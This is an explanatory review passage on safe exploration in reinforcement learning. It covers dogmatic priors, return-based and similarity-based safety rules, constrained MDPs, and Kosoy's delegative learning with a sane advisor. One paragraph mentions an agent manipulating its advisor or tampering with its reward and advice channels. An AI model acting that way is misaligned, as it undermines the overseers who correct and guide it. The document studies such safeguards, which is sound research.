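Shah agreed that guaranteeing zero accidents would need an advisor who already meets that standard, but thought this too pessimistic about exploration in general. He argued that once an agent has a good model of the world, it can explore where it is unsure of the reward but confident that nothing permanent will go wrong. For example, when he tries a new food, he doesn't know whether he'll like it but is quite confident that it won't poison him. This is a sensible way to explore, and careful adults do it, but it requires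 prior confidence about what is safe, which Shah didn't get by trying poisonous foods.

Another commenter concluded that even weak optimality is too strong a requirement and asked how to make weaker guarantees that are still useful. Cohen didn't think there was a good answer, and suggested only the guarantee he and Hutter had proved for Mentee, that it eventually does at least as well as its advisor would from the same position. The commenter suggested comparing an agent with the best performer in some class of algorithms too simple to contain the perfect answer, but couldn't find a class that worked, since even a simple algorithm can find the perfect answer by luck.

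AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal and may decide that further exploration is not worth the risk, which the paper calls reasonable. Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to the forum, asked why, then, agents shouldn't simply maximize expected reward given their beliefs and forget about asymptotic optimality. Cohen replied that an advisor would be there to help exactly such an agent. How much it explores and learns depends entirely on its initial beliefs, and almost any policy is the best one for *some* set of initial beliefs. He thought that such an agent would balance learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but saw no guarantee that it would find the right balance.

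## Can caution or prior beliefs take the place of an advisor?

An agent with no advisor can still avoid a trap if it starts with the right knowledge. That knowledge can be part of its prior beliefs about how the world works.

A Bayes-optimal agent starts with a prior, which gives each hypothesis about its world a probability, and updates these probabilities as evidence comes in. Like AIXI, it follows the plan with the highest expected reward across all the hypotheses. It has no separate drive to explore, so it tries an unfamiliar action only if the possible gain, including the value of what it would learn, outweighs the possible loss.

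### When exploring stops being worth it

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* gives a small example. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 has two actions. The familiar one always yields a reward of 1/2. The other yields 0 before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second action never yielding a reward, and probability $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to each starting step $i$, which is 1/4 for step 0, 1/12 for step 1, and less for each later step.

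Suppose the agent tries the second action once, at step 0. With probability 1/4 it earns 1 forever. Otherwise it earns nothing on that step and goes back to the familiar action. The try is worth

$$0.25\cdot 1+0.75\cdot 0.9\cdot 0.5=0.5875,$$

against 0.5 for never trying, so a Bayes-optimal agent has to explore early in its life.

Now suppose the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100. The probability that the action never pays rises to 102/103, which leaves 1/103 for all the later starting steps together. Even if the action were certain to pay at once in those remaining cases, another try would be worth at most

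$$\tfrac{102}{103}\cdot 0.45+\tfrac{1}{103}\cdot 1\approx 0.455 .$$

This is less than 0.5, so the agent permanently gives up on the second action, which is the right choice given its beliefs. If that action in fact starts to yield reward at step 200, the agent misses out on half a point per step from then on, or 400 points by step 1,000.

This example has no trap, since a failed try loses only half a point. Making failure fatal shows how the same agent treats a real danger. Let $p$ be its credence that the untried action would yield a reward of 1 at every step from now on, and suppose it will try only once. If failure loses one step's reward, trying is worthwhile when $p$ exceeds $(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$. If failure is fatal, trying is worth $p$ and the familiar action is worth 1/2, so $p$ has to exceed 1/2.

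| Discount factor | Credence needed if failure loses one step | Credence needed if failure is fatal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 50% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 50% |

A more farsighted agent will test something harmless for a smaller chance of benefit, but it is no more willing to try things that might kill it. An asymptotically optimal agent lacks this caution.

But this caution depends on how accurate $p$ is. An agent that assigns heaven a 60% probability when the truth is hell will jump, and nothing it sees beforehand can correct that estimate, as in the two-world example.

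### A prior that forbids exploration

An agent can also be too cautious to learn anything. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that AIXI will stick to almost any policy if its prior leads it to expect ruin for deviating. They call such a prior dogmatic.

Let $\xi$ be the mixture of all computable worlds under an ordinary prior, and let $\pi$ be any computable policy, however poor. Let $\nu$ be a world that behaves just like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the agent first departs from $\pi$. A new mixture gives $\nu$ a weight of 1/2 and $\xi$ a weight of $\varepsilon/2$, for some small $\varepsilon$.

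1. While the agent follows $\pi$, the two worlds predict exactly the same observations. No evidence can favor one over the other, so the agent's credence in $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ forever.
2. If the agent departs from $\pi$, it earns 0 in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$. Departing is therefore worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$.
3. As long as the agent expects more than $\varepsilon$ from following $\pi$, it follows $\pi$.

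With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the agent is 95% sure that any departure from its policy leads to hell, and it values a departure at no more than 0.048. So once it has learned that its usual slot-machine lever pays out one time in ten, it will keep pulling that lever, even if the one beside it pays out nine times in ten. In Leike and Hutter's example, an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can hold it to a policy that gets every third bit right, which is worse than random guessing.

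The agent's predictions about its own policy still become accurate, but it never finds out about the alternatives.

Leike and Hutter point out that other Bayesian agents have the same problem if their priors can be reweighted freely. A version of the proof in Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives every world in the class a twin that behaves identically under $\pi$ but punishes any departure from it. The dogmatic prior puts far more weight on the twin than on the original. One exception is an agent that cares only about its next reward, which is, in Leike and Hutter's words, "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it." Another is an agent that considers only ergodic MDPs and looks further and further ahead as time passes. Its Bayes-optimal policy does become optimal, since no world in that class contains a hell.

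Nobody would choose such a prior on purpose, and Leike and Hutter think it should count as unnatural, but it is hard to exclude. A universal prior favors worlds with short programs, so it depends on the programming language. Requiring a language that is easy to translate to and from some standard one would do little to exclude the dogmatic prior. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, a program in the standard language needs only about five extra bits to run in the dogmatic one when $\varepsilon=0.05$. Translating the other way takes little more than a description of the standard language, $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$, and $\pi$ can be as simple as "always pull the left lever." The requirement also leaves open which language should be the standard.

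A belief that any departure means ruin is also sometimes correct. A robot crossing a narrow ledge should hold it, but as long as the robot stays on the path, it sees the same things whether there is a cliff or a meadow beside it. Extra exploration would overcome the dogmatic belief, but Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp, for example, has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

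### Going only where there is probably a way back

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel let an agent explore freely provided that it can probably get back to where it started. They give the example of skiers, who avoid skiing down into a valley with no lift.

Their rule is based on a hypothetical recall of the agent at a random time $T$. An exploration policy is $\delta$-safe if some return policy would bring the agent from its position at time $T$ back to its home state with probability at least $\delta$, a safety level that the designer chooses. This probability accounts for both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about the world.

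The rule requires a single return policy that works well across the agent's whole belief. Several simpler rules fail, including one that requires only that a way back exists in each world the agent considers possible. Suppose the way back is on the left in half of those worlds and on the right in the other half, and a wrong turn is fatal. The agent can then be certain that a way back exists and still have only an even chance of taking it.

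The agent also cannot plan as if its average estimate were the truth. Suppose a door is equally likely to be permanently jammed or to open every time. A planner that uses the average, a 50% chance of opening on each attempt, will conclude that at least one of ten attempts will succeed with probability 99.9%, when the true probability is 50%.

Moldovan and Abbeel illustrate the rule with a small grid in which each square's height is initially equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The agent can drop down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of the squares next to it. At one point it could move east, where there is much more to discover, but the only way back would be through a square it hasn't seen. Four of the five possible heights for that square would let the agent return. Moving east is therefore safe with probability 0.8, so an agent with $\delta=1$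 stays where it is.

Finding out whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm therefore uses a stricter condition that it can check efficiently. This condition errs towards caution, and in the grid example it raises the estimated risk of the eastward move from 20% to 40%.

They also simulated a rover for 15,000 steps on a real 2 km by 1 km Martian landscape and measured what share of its uncertainty about the terrain the rover removed.

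| Safety level $\delta$ | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy of the height map) |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No safety rule | 3,214 |

Without the rule, the rover soon drove into a crater and could not get out, so it learned less than half as much as it did with even the most cautious setting in the table. Caution can therefore improve exploration where traps are common, but it can also limit exploration. At $\delta=1$, the rover couldn't explore at all.

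The rover's belief about danger came from a satellite height map, an estimate of the map's errors, and the slopes the vehicle could manage. The safety level is a probability under that belief, so a bad map makes it unreliable. It also applies to each plan separately, and the agent makes a new plan at every step. A rover that took the full 2% risk on each of 100 plans, with independent risks, would have a 13% chance of surviving them all.

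### Going only where things resemble safe ground

A map of the whole area is a lot to ask for. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, let the agent work out what is safe from nearby measurements. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes that each state has a safety value that must stay above a threshold $h$, and that this value cannot change too quickly from one place to the next. If $l(s')$ is a cautious lower estimate of the value at a state $s'$ that the agent has already cleared, then a new state $s$ counts as safe when

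$$l(s')-L\,d(s,s')\ \ge\ h .$$

Here $d(s,s')$ is the distance between the two states and $L$ is the most that the safety value can change per unit of distance.

Suppose the ground under a rover must have a firmness of at least 2, and firmness changes by at most 1 per meter. If the rover is confident that the firmness where it stands is at least 5, it can count everything within 3 meters as safe. It drives to the edge of that circle, finds a firmness of at least 4, and clears another 2 meters beyond. By repeating this, it can cover a large area while driving only on ground it has cleared. But if firmness can in fact change by 3 per meter, ground that the rover counted as safe may give way a little more than 1 meter from the first reading.

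A safe state can still be a dead end, so SafeMDP lets the agent enter a state only if the agent can reach it from the cleared area and get back through states classified as safe. Of the states the agent may visit, SafeMDP picks the most uncertain one that could help enlarge the cleared area.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, to within a chosen accuracy. The agent needs a set of safe states to start from, without which they call the task "hopeless". It also needs the value of $L$, a description of how smoothly safety varies, and exact knowledge of where each action leads. Moldovan and Abbeel had argued that safety can't in general be a property of states, because it can depend on how often the agent visits them. For example, a path with a 1% chance of a rockfall is fairly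 safe to cross once but very dangerous to cross 100 times. Turchetta and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that no action has a random outcome.

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a 120 by 70 meter patch of Mars with a hill too steep to climb and a crater too steep to leave. Within 525 measurements, it explored over 80% of the safely reachable area. A version that didn't check for a way back soon had no safe path to its next target. Another version checked for a way back but ignored steepness, and it crossed the rim of the crater and attempted an unsafe move. The experiment supports the theorem less strongly than it may appear to, because the researchers tuned the smoothness settings to make exploration both safe and useful on this terrain. They also used narrower safety margins than the theorem requires and did not rely on $L$ to decide which states were safe.

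The similarity rule is well suited to dangers that build up gradually, but the floor beside a stairwell is flat right up to the edge, so a robot can't detect the drop unless it can measure what lies ahead. The rule can also be too strict. If a strip of unsafe ground separates the agent from a much better region, SafeMDP will never cross it, even if a single quick crossing would do no harm.

### Staying within a limit that the designer sets

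Neither SafeMDP nor the return rule tells an agent how much damage is acceptable in pursuit of reward. Constrained MDPs do. They add a second signal, the cost, and a budget $d$, and ask for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d,$$

where $J_r$ is the expected total reward and $J_c$ the expected total cost. Some papers use a "utility" that must stay above a threshold, which comes to the same thing.

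An agent can know its budget without knowing which actions will exceed it. If it has to find out by acting, it needs a safe starting point, and the strongest recent guarantees assume that the designer provides a safe policy.

*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm whose policy, with high probability, meets the constraint in every one of $K$ episodes, while its regret grows only like $\sqrt{K}$. The algorithm works in large environments with a linear structure, and its computing time does not depend on the number of states. The agent considers only policies that meet the constraint even under a pessimistic estimate, and picks the one with the highest plausible reward.

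An agent that picks only policies whose cautious estimates meet the requirement may have nothing to pick at the start. Suppose the expected utility has to be at least 5 and the designer's safe policy achieves 6. With hardly any data, the cautious estimate for every policy may be below 5, including the safe one. So the agent runs the safe policy and collects data until its uncertainty about that policy is small compared with the margin of 1. After that, it can mix in a little of a better policy and still be sure of staying above 5. In the simplest setting, with one decision per episode, Kitamura and colleagues show that the number of episodes spent on the safe policy grows only with the logarithm of $K$. A smaller margin slows learning, and halving it doubles the main term of their regret bound. Whether a better algorithm could avoid this is an open question.

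*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm for continuous states and actions, as in robotics. SOOPER learns a model of the world, including how uncertain that model is, and keeps the designer's safe policy in reserve. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the safe policy from there on. If the sum is below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the safe policy chooses. For example, with a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 4, the agent would take an action with a pessimistic estimate of 5, but not one with an estimate of 7.

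SOOPER explores more boldly inside the learned model, where a run ends as soon as the safe policy would need to take over. The agent is credited only with a low estimate of what the safe policy would earn from there, so it learns rewarding routes that don't trigger a takeover. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode meets the constraint, and they also bound the total regret. They report better safety and performance than rival methods on two standard sets of simulated tasks, and they also tested SOOPER on a real robot.

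Besides the cost function and the budget, the proof requires the designer to supply a safe policy, limits on how abruptly the world can change from one state to the next, and a model with accurate uncertainty estimates. Wendl and colleagues suggest getting the safe policy from recorded data or from a simulator whose error has a known limit.

Both results also depend on resets between episodes, and both limit only the *expected* total cost. If a crash has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.01, a policy that crashes in 1% of episodes satisfies the constraint. Over 1,000 episodes, it would crash about ten times. A company with spare robots might accept this, but a single robot with no replacement would be no safer than the delivery robot that always drove through the crowd. Setting the budget to zero doesn't solve the problem. Kitamura and colleagues require a policy that is safe by a positive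 margin, and Wendl and colleagues require the best policy to stay strictly below the budget. Costs are never negative, so neither condition can hold when the budget is zero.

*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) assumes that a safe policy exists but doesn't require the designer to supply one. It limits the expected cost at each step, so a low-cost step can't offset a high-cost one. In exchange for not needing a known safe policy, it allows violations during exploration and bounds only their total. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) guarantees zero violation only for the policy that the algorithm returns after learning, and it allows bounded violations during learning. These guarantees are useful when each violation does minor, recoverable harm, but even one violation may be too many if it can lead into a trap.

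### When people can write the knowledge down

In all of these methods, a person supplies in advance the knowledge that an advisor would otherwise provide, as a prior, a measure of similarity, or a constraint with a safe fallback policy. This can work well when sensors can measure the danger, it changes gradually, and engineers know roughly where the limit lies. Slopes on Mars meet all three conditions. It also helps if people can test the fallback policy somewhere that failure does no lasting harm.

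Even then, someone has to decide what a safety limit means before it can protect the agent. The two Mars experiments modeled the same rover and cited the same engineering guide, but Moldovan and Abbeel let it climb slopes of up to 5 degrees, while Turchetta and colleagues set its limit at 30 degrees and stopped it at 25 as a precaution. Some of the difference may be because Moldovan and Abbeel used 20-meter squares and Turchetta and colleagues used 1-meter squares.

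Knowledge of a danger is much harder to write down when the danger depends on context, as in surgery, where the same cut can be routine in one patient and fatal in another. It is harder still when people avoid a danger without realizing they do, which Cohen, Catt and Hutter think is common in complex environments. A person may never carry out some very dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and may not recognize the danger if an agent proposes it. Nobody would think to list such a sequence as forbidden, but an agent that does only what it has seen the person do would avoid it too.

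## How does an agent learn from an advisor which actions are safe?

No agent can do well in both World A and World B on its own, because the two worlds look the same until it acts. If an advisor who knows which world it is acts in the agent's place, the advisor takes $a$ in World A and $b$ in World B, so the agent can tell which world it is in before it risks anything itself.

Real advisors make mistakes, may take the best action only occasionally, and can't make every decision forever. The agent therefore needs a rule for when to delegate a decision to the advisor and a way to learn from what the advisor does. Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning provides both, along with a proof that the agent's regret is sublinear even when there are traps.

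### From "ask for help" to a sane advisor

The setting in which an agent can "ask for help" predates the proof. Kosoy credits it to Clouse, citing a 1997 report titled *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*. Clouse's 1996 dissertation of the same title is about combining reinforcement learning with apprentice learning, in which a program learns from an expert. When Kosoy took up the setting in 2017, she could find few theoretical results about it.

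Her first version, in the post *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), requires a lot from the advisor. The agent doesn't know how its world works or what earns a reward, and it never sees the rewards. It has to infer what is good from what the advisor does, hence the word "inverse" in the name.

Kosoy gives a small example with three actions: one is fatal, one earns nothing, and one earns a point each time. The agent doesn't know which is which, so there are six possible worlds. It delegates to the advisor for a while, then always takes the action the advisor took most often. This works only if the advisor takes the best action more often than any other.

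The advisor in this version can be a "soft maximizer", which takes each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's value. Kosoy specifies only how reliable the advisor must become as the horizon $t$ grows. As an illustration, if all the constants are 1 and the horizon is a million steps, the advisor has to take the useful action only about 1% more often than the idle one, because one idle step loses just one point. But its probability of taking the fatal action must be around $e^{-10{,}000}$ or less.

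This advisor would earn only about half a point per step on its own, because it takes the idle action almost half the time. The agent eventually earns nearly 1 point per step. Over $t$ steps, it delegates to the advisor on the order of $t^{2/3}$ times, or about 10,000 times in a million steps.

A commenter on the post derived this exponent. Suppose the agent delegates whenever acting alone would lose more than a limit that shrinks like $t^{-1/x}$. Over $t$ steps, the agent's own choices then lose about $t^{1-1/x}$ in total. A lower limit also means more delegations, about $t^{2/x}$, and each one loses something because the advisor is imperfect. The two losses grow at the same rate when $1-1/x=2/x$, which gives $x=3$ and $t^{2/3}$ delegations.

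Another commenter asked how the agent's regret could be sublinear if a soft maximizer always has some chance of entering the trap. If that chance were a fixed $p$, the expected loss would grow like $pt$. Kosoy replied that in her setting the advisor and the agent both adapt their policies to the horizon. They become more careful as the horizon grows, and the chance of entering the trap goes to zero.

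The theorem covers very general worlds, not just MDPs. It applies to any Bayes-optimal agent whose prior includes the true world, as long as the advisor is reliable under every hypothesis the agent considers. Such an advisor can help the agent overcome a dogmatic prior. An agent that expects hell if it lets go of its usual lever can't safely test that belief. But if it delegates and sees the advisor pull the other lever, it has strong evidence against the belief, because a reliable advisor would almost never pull a lever that led to hell. Kosoy also considers an advisor that has only beliefs about the world. The agent then approaches the best performance those beliefs allow, which she thinks is arguably the most one can expect.

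In October 2017 Kosoy published a second version, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, in which the agent does see its rewards. It can therefore compare safe actions for itself, and the advisor no longer has to favor the best one. The advisor only has to be what Kosoy calls "sane", which means that it avoids fatal actions and takes a good one often enough for the agent to notice.

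In the 2019 paper, which makes the definition precise, $\upsilon(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the advisor takes action $a$ in state $s$. The advisor is $\epsilon$-sane if two conditions hold in every state:

1. It never takes an action that destroys long-run value. In symbols, $\upsilon(a\mid s)>0$ only if $a\in\mathcal{A}^0(s)$.
2. It takes some Blackwell optimal action with a probability greater than $\epsilon$.

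A sane advisor can perform poorly. An advisor that takes the robot's ten-step wrong turn 80% of the time and the right route 20% of the time is sane for any $\epsilon$ below 0.2. With slot machines, where no action is fatal, an advisor that picks machines at random is also sane.

The first condition is far stricter. An advisor isn't sane if it has even a one-in-a-million chance of driving into the stairwell, or if it sometimes sends the delivery robot through the crowd when the safe route yields as much reward in the long run. The conditions also apply to states the advisor would never have entered by itself. Because $\upsilon$ depends only on the current state, the advisor can't get tired or change its habits.

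In her October post, Kosoy concedes that even a somewhat looser version of these conditions is "unrealistic for humans in the real world". Assuming that the advisor already avoids every catastrophe also excludes advisors who need the agent's help to prevent one. She considered that case in a later post, *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*.

The looser version allows for "corrupt" states, in which the advisor or the reward signal stops being reliable, for instance because the agent has manipulated the advisor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported Kosoy's work, wrote in *New paper* (2019), its announcement of the 2019 paper, that under certain assumptions the agent's reward and advice channels are never tampered with. Kosoy left this result out of the paper for lack of space.

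The result covers MDPs with traps, not only ergodic ones. One reader of the October post suspected otherwise because one of the proofs discards unreachable states. Those are states the agent can't reach from its starting state. The agent can reach a trap, even though it can't leave, so traps stay in the model.

### The algorithm

The 2019 algorithm is a version of Thompson sampling with a safety check before every action.

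The agent starts with a list of $N$ hypotheses, all equally likely. Each hypothesis describes where every action leads and how the advisor behaves, and under each one the advisor is sane. The agent knows from the start how much reward each state gives. Its designer sets two numbers, an interval length $\tau$ and a probability threshold $\eta$. The agent then proceeds as follows.

1. At the start of each interval of $\tau$ steps, it samples one hypothesis at random, according to their current probabilities.
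2. At each step, it finds the best action for its current state under the sampled hypothesis.
3. It checks that action against every hypothesis still on the list. If the advisor might take the action in this state under all of them, the agent takes it.
4. If the advisor would never take the action under at least one of them, the agent delegates. The advisor acts, and the agent sees both the action and the state it leads to.
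5. Whoever acted, the agent updates the probability of each hypothesis by Bayes' rule.
6. It drops any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below $\eta$ and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.

Sometimes the agent drops the sampled hypothesis partway through an interval. For the rest of the interval, it takes any action that passes the check in step 3, and delegates to the advisor if no action passes.

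The check works because the advisor is sane and so never takes an action that destroys long-run value. As long as the true hypothesis is on the list, any action that passes is one the real advisor might take. The agent doesn't need to have seen the advisor take the action, because step 3 uses the agent's hypotheses about the advisor and doesn't require asking the advisor anything.

The check can fail for a safe action, because an advisor may avoid it out of habit. The agent can't tell habit from caution at this point, so it delegates in both cases. The check doesn't rule out every best action, because the second condition of sanity requires the advisor to take at least one of them with probability above $\epsilon$.

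### A worked example

Suppose an agent has two actions. Action $a$ always gives a reward of 0.5. Action $c$ gives a reward of 1 in world 0, but in world 1 it leads to a dead end where the reward is 0 forever. The advisor takes $c$ 10% of the time in world 0 and never in world 1. Otherwise it takes $a$. The agent starts by assigning probability 1/2 to each world and discards a world when its probability falls below 0.05.

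In the first interval, the agent is equally likely to sample either world. If it samples world 1, the best action is $a$, which the advisor might take in either world, so the agent takes it without asking. It learns nothing from this, because $a$ has the same effect in both worlds. If it samples world 0, the best action is $c$. The advisor would never take $c$ in world 1, so the agent delegates.

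One sight of $c$ settles the matter. The probability of world 1 drops to zero, and from then on the agent takes $c$ itself and never delegates again. If the advisor takes $a$ instead, the evidence is weak, because the advisor does that 90% of the time in world 0 and always in world 1. After $n$ delegations without a single $c$,

$$P(\text{world }0)=\frac{0.9^n}{1+0.9^n}.$$

| Delegations without $c$ | Probability of world 0 | Chance of seeing no $c$ for this long if world 0 is true |
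|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 7 | 32% | 48% |
| 14 | 19% | 23% |
| 21 | 9.9% | 11% |
| 27 | 5.5% | 5.8% |
| 28 | 4.97% | 5.2% |

After the 28th delegation, the agent drops world 0 and takes $a$ from then on. If world 1 is true, this is the right choice, and the agent has lost nothing by delegating, since both it and the advisor took $a$ at every step. With intervals of ten steps, the process takes about 15 intervals on average, because the agent delegates only in intervals for which it has sampled world 0, and it samples that world less often as it comes to look less likely.

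If world 0 is true, the agent has about a 95% chance of seeing $c$ in time. It delegates 9.5 times on average and then earns 1 per step. Always delegating would earn an average of only 0.55 per step, so the agent does much better than the advisor. It can do this because it sees the rewards and the advisor has shown it that $c$ is safe.

But the agent also has a 5.2% chance of dropping the true world and earning only half a point per step. The expected loss from this error is 0.026 points per step, or 26 points over 1,000 steps and 26,000 over a million. So if the threshold stays at 0.05, the agent's regret grows linearly with the horizon. The designer has to lower the threshold for longer horizons. At a threshold of 0.005, the agent needs 51 delegations to rule out world 0, and its chance of doing so wrongly is about 0.5%.

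In this example the agent can err only by being too cautious, but a small change in the advisor's habits can lead it to make a fatal mistake. Suppose there is a third action, $b$, that always pays 0.5, just like $a$. In world 0 the advisor takes $c$ 1% of the time and $a$ otherwise. In world 1 it takes $b$ 20% of the time and $a$ otherwise. A long run of $a$ is now evidence for world 0, because $b$ would probably have appeared in world 1. After 14 delegations that all show $a$, the agent drops world 1 and takes $c$. If world 1 is true, this has about a 4% chance of happening, and taking $c$ is fatal. Kosoy describes dropping unlikely hypotheses as a way for the agent to take "calculated risks".

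### Why the agent eventually stops asking

If the agent never dropped a hypothesis, it could delegate because of one with a probability of one in a billion, and it would learn almost nothing from the advisor's answer. The threshold ensures that every remaining hypothesis has a probability of at least $\eta$, so each delegation resolves a real disagreement.

Suppose the agent delegates because the action it wants fails the check. The advisor takes that action with probability above $\epsilon$ under the sampled hypothesis, but never takes it under at least one other hypothesis. Both hypotheses have probability at least $\eta$, so observing the advisor's choice should shift the agent's beliefs whether or not the advisor takes the action.

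Suppose the agent has dropped the sampled hypothesis and no action passes the check. Then, for every action, the advisor would never take it under at least one hypothesis on the list. So whatever action the advisor takes refutes at least one of those hypotheses.

Kosoy measures the gain by the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. With $N$ equally likely hypotheses, the agent starts with an entropy of $\ln N$. Each delegation is expected to remove at least some fixed amount of it, on the order of $\eta\epsilon$, and entropy can't fall below zero. The expected number of delegations is therefore at most

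$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta\,\ln\!\big(1+\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{1/\epsilon-1}\big)}\;\approx\;\frac{2.7\,\ln N}{\eta\,\epsilon}.$$

In the example with two actions, the agent starts with an entropy of $\ln 2$, or 0.69. The first delegation is expected to lower the entropy by 0.036. Even when world 0 is about to fall below the threshold, a delegation is expected to lower it by 0.015. The general formula is based on a reduction of only 0.0019 per delegation, so it allows up to 365 delegations, though the agent never needs more than 28. The formula has to cover the least informative disagreement possible, and most disagreements give the agent more information.

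The proof works only if the agent's beliefs are correct given its evidence, and they aren't if the agent has dropped the true hypothesis. Kosoy therefore proves the result for an imaginary agent that learns which hypothesis is true at the moment the real agent would drop it. She then shows that the two agents behave differently with probability at most about $\eta N$. This bound holds because an agent that starts with $N$ hypotheses can drop one at most $N-1$ times before its list is empty, and each time the chance of dropping the true one is at most $\eta$.

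### The guarantee

The agent's regret has four sources, and the theorem has a term for each. Averaged over the $N$ hypotheses and up to a constant factor, the normalized regret is at most

$$\eta N+\frac{\bar{\mathfrak{t}}}{\tau}+\sqrt{\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\tau\ln N}{\eta}}+\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\tau\ln N}{\eta^2}\Big(\frac{1}{\epsilon}+|\mathcal{A}|\Big),$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $\bar{\mathfrak{t}}$ is the average of $\mathfrak{t}_M$, the measure of how much a nonfatal error can lose.

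The term $\eta N$ comes from the chance of dropping the true hypothesis. The term with $\bar{\mathfrak{t}}$ covers recoverable errors, which can leave the agent in a poor position at the end of an interval. Longer intervals make this happen less often. The square-root term is the reward the agent loses by acting on wrong hypotheses before its observations correct them. The last term, the loss from delegating, is pessimistic because the proof treats any interval that contains a delegation as if it earned no reward.

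The designer can't make all four small just by choosing one extreme setting. Lowering $\eta$ protects the true hypothesis but makes the agent delegate more. Lengthening the intervals reduces the loss from recoverable errors but commits the agent to wrong hypotheses for longer. Kosoy lets $\eta$ shrink like $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ and $\tau$ grow like $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. The last term, for example, then shrinks like

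$$(1-\gamma)\cdot(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}\cdot(1-\gamma)^{-1/2}=(1-\gamma)^{1/4},$$

and the other three shrink at the same rate.

So the normalized regret is of order $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, and the number of delegations is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. The table sets every constant in these rates to 1, but the actual constants are large, so the table shows only how the quantities scale with $1-\gamma$.

| Horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ | Share of reward lost | Total points lost | Delegations |
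|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 10 |
| 100 million | 1% | 1 million | 100 |
| 1 trillion | 0.1% | 1 billion | 1,000 |

As its horizon grows, the agent asks for help more times in total, but the fraction of steps on which it asks shrinks toward zero. The share of reward it loses falls slowly, since halving that share takes a horizon 16 times as long.

The limit on delegations also holds only with high probability. If the agent drops the true hypothesis, the theorem does not limit how often it delegates afterwards. The probability of dropping the true hypothesis shrinks at the same slow rate as the regret.

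The settings depend on the discount factor, so the designer has to choose the horizon in advance. An agent tuned for 10,000 steps doesn't have the same guarantee over a million, because its threshold is too high. The small chance of a permanent error is harmless over the shorter horizon but adds up to a large loss over the longer one.

Each agent is in only one world, so its designer will usually want a guarantee for every hypothesis, not for the average. If the average regret over $N$ worlds is at most some number, the regret in any one of them is at most $N$ times that number. With this extra factor, Kosoy's bound for every world on the list is

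$$\mathrm{Regret}\;<\;C\,\Big(N^6\,\ln N\,\Big(\frac{1}{\epsilon}+|\mathcal{A}|\Big)(\bar{\mathfrak{t}}+1)\Big)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$$

for some constant $C$, provided that the horizon is long enough. The guarantee compares the agent with the best possible policy, not with the advisor. That is unusually strong for an agent that learns from an advisor. An agent for much broader worlds in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), for instance, has sublinear regret only relative to its best advisor.

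### When the bound guarantees nothing

The fourth root of $N^6$ is $N^{3/2}$, so the bound rises steeply with the number of hypotheses. Normalized regret can never exceed 1, which is the loss when an agent earns no reward but could have earned the maximum, so a bound above 1 gives no information.

The next table shows how long the horizon must be before the bound guarantees anything. It uses $\epsilon=0.1$, two actions and $\bar{\mathfrak{t}}=1$, roughly the values in the worked example. Kosoy doesn't give a value for $C$, so the table uses 1.

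| Hypotheses $N$ | $N^{3/2}$ | Horizon at which the bound falls to 1 | Horizon at which the bound falls to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 1,100 | 11 million |
| 10 | 32 | 55 million | 550 billion |
| 100 | 1,000 | $1.1\times10^{14}$ | $1.1\times10^{18}$ |
| 1,000 | 32,000 | $1.7\times10^{20}$ | $1.7\times10^{24}$ |

Even a simple problem can produce a thousand hypotheses. If a warehouse has ten doors and the robot doesn't know which of them open onto a drop, there are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible worlds. The bound only just begins to rule out losing everything at a horizon of $1.7\times10^{20}$ steps, which is about 5 billion years at a thousand decisions per second. With twenty doors there are about a million possible worlds, and $N^{3/2}$ is about a billion.

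Much of this comes from requiring a guarantee for every world. A bound on the average over all the hypotheses has a factor of $N^{1/2}$ instead of $N^{3/2}$. With 1,000 hypotheses, the average bound falls to 1 at a horizon of about 170 million steps, or two days at the same speed. Reducing it to 0.1 would still take more than 50 years.

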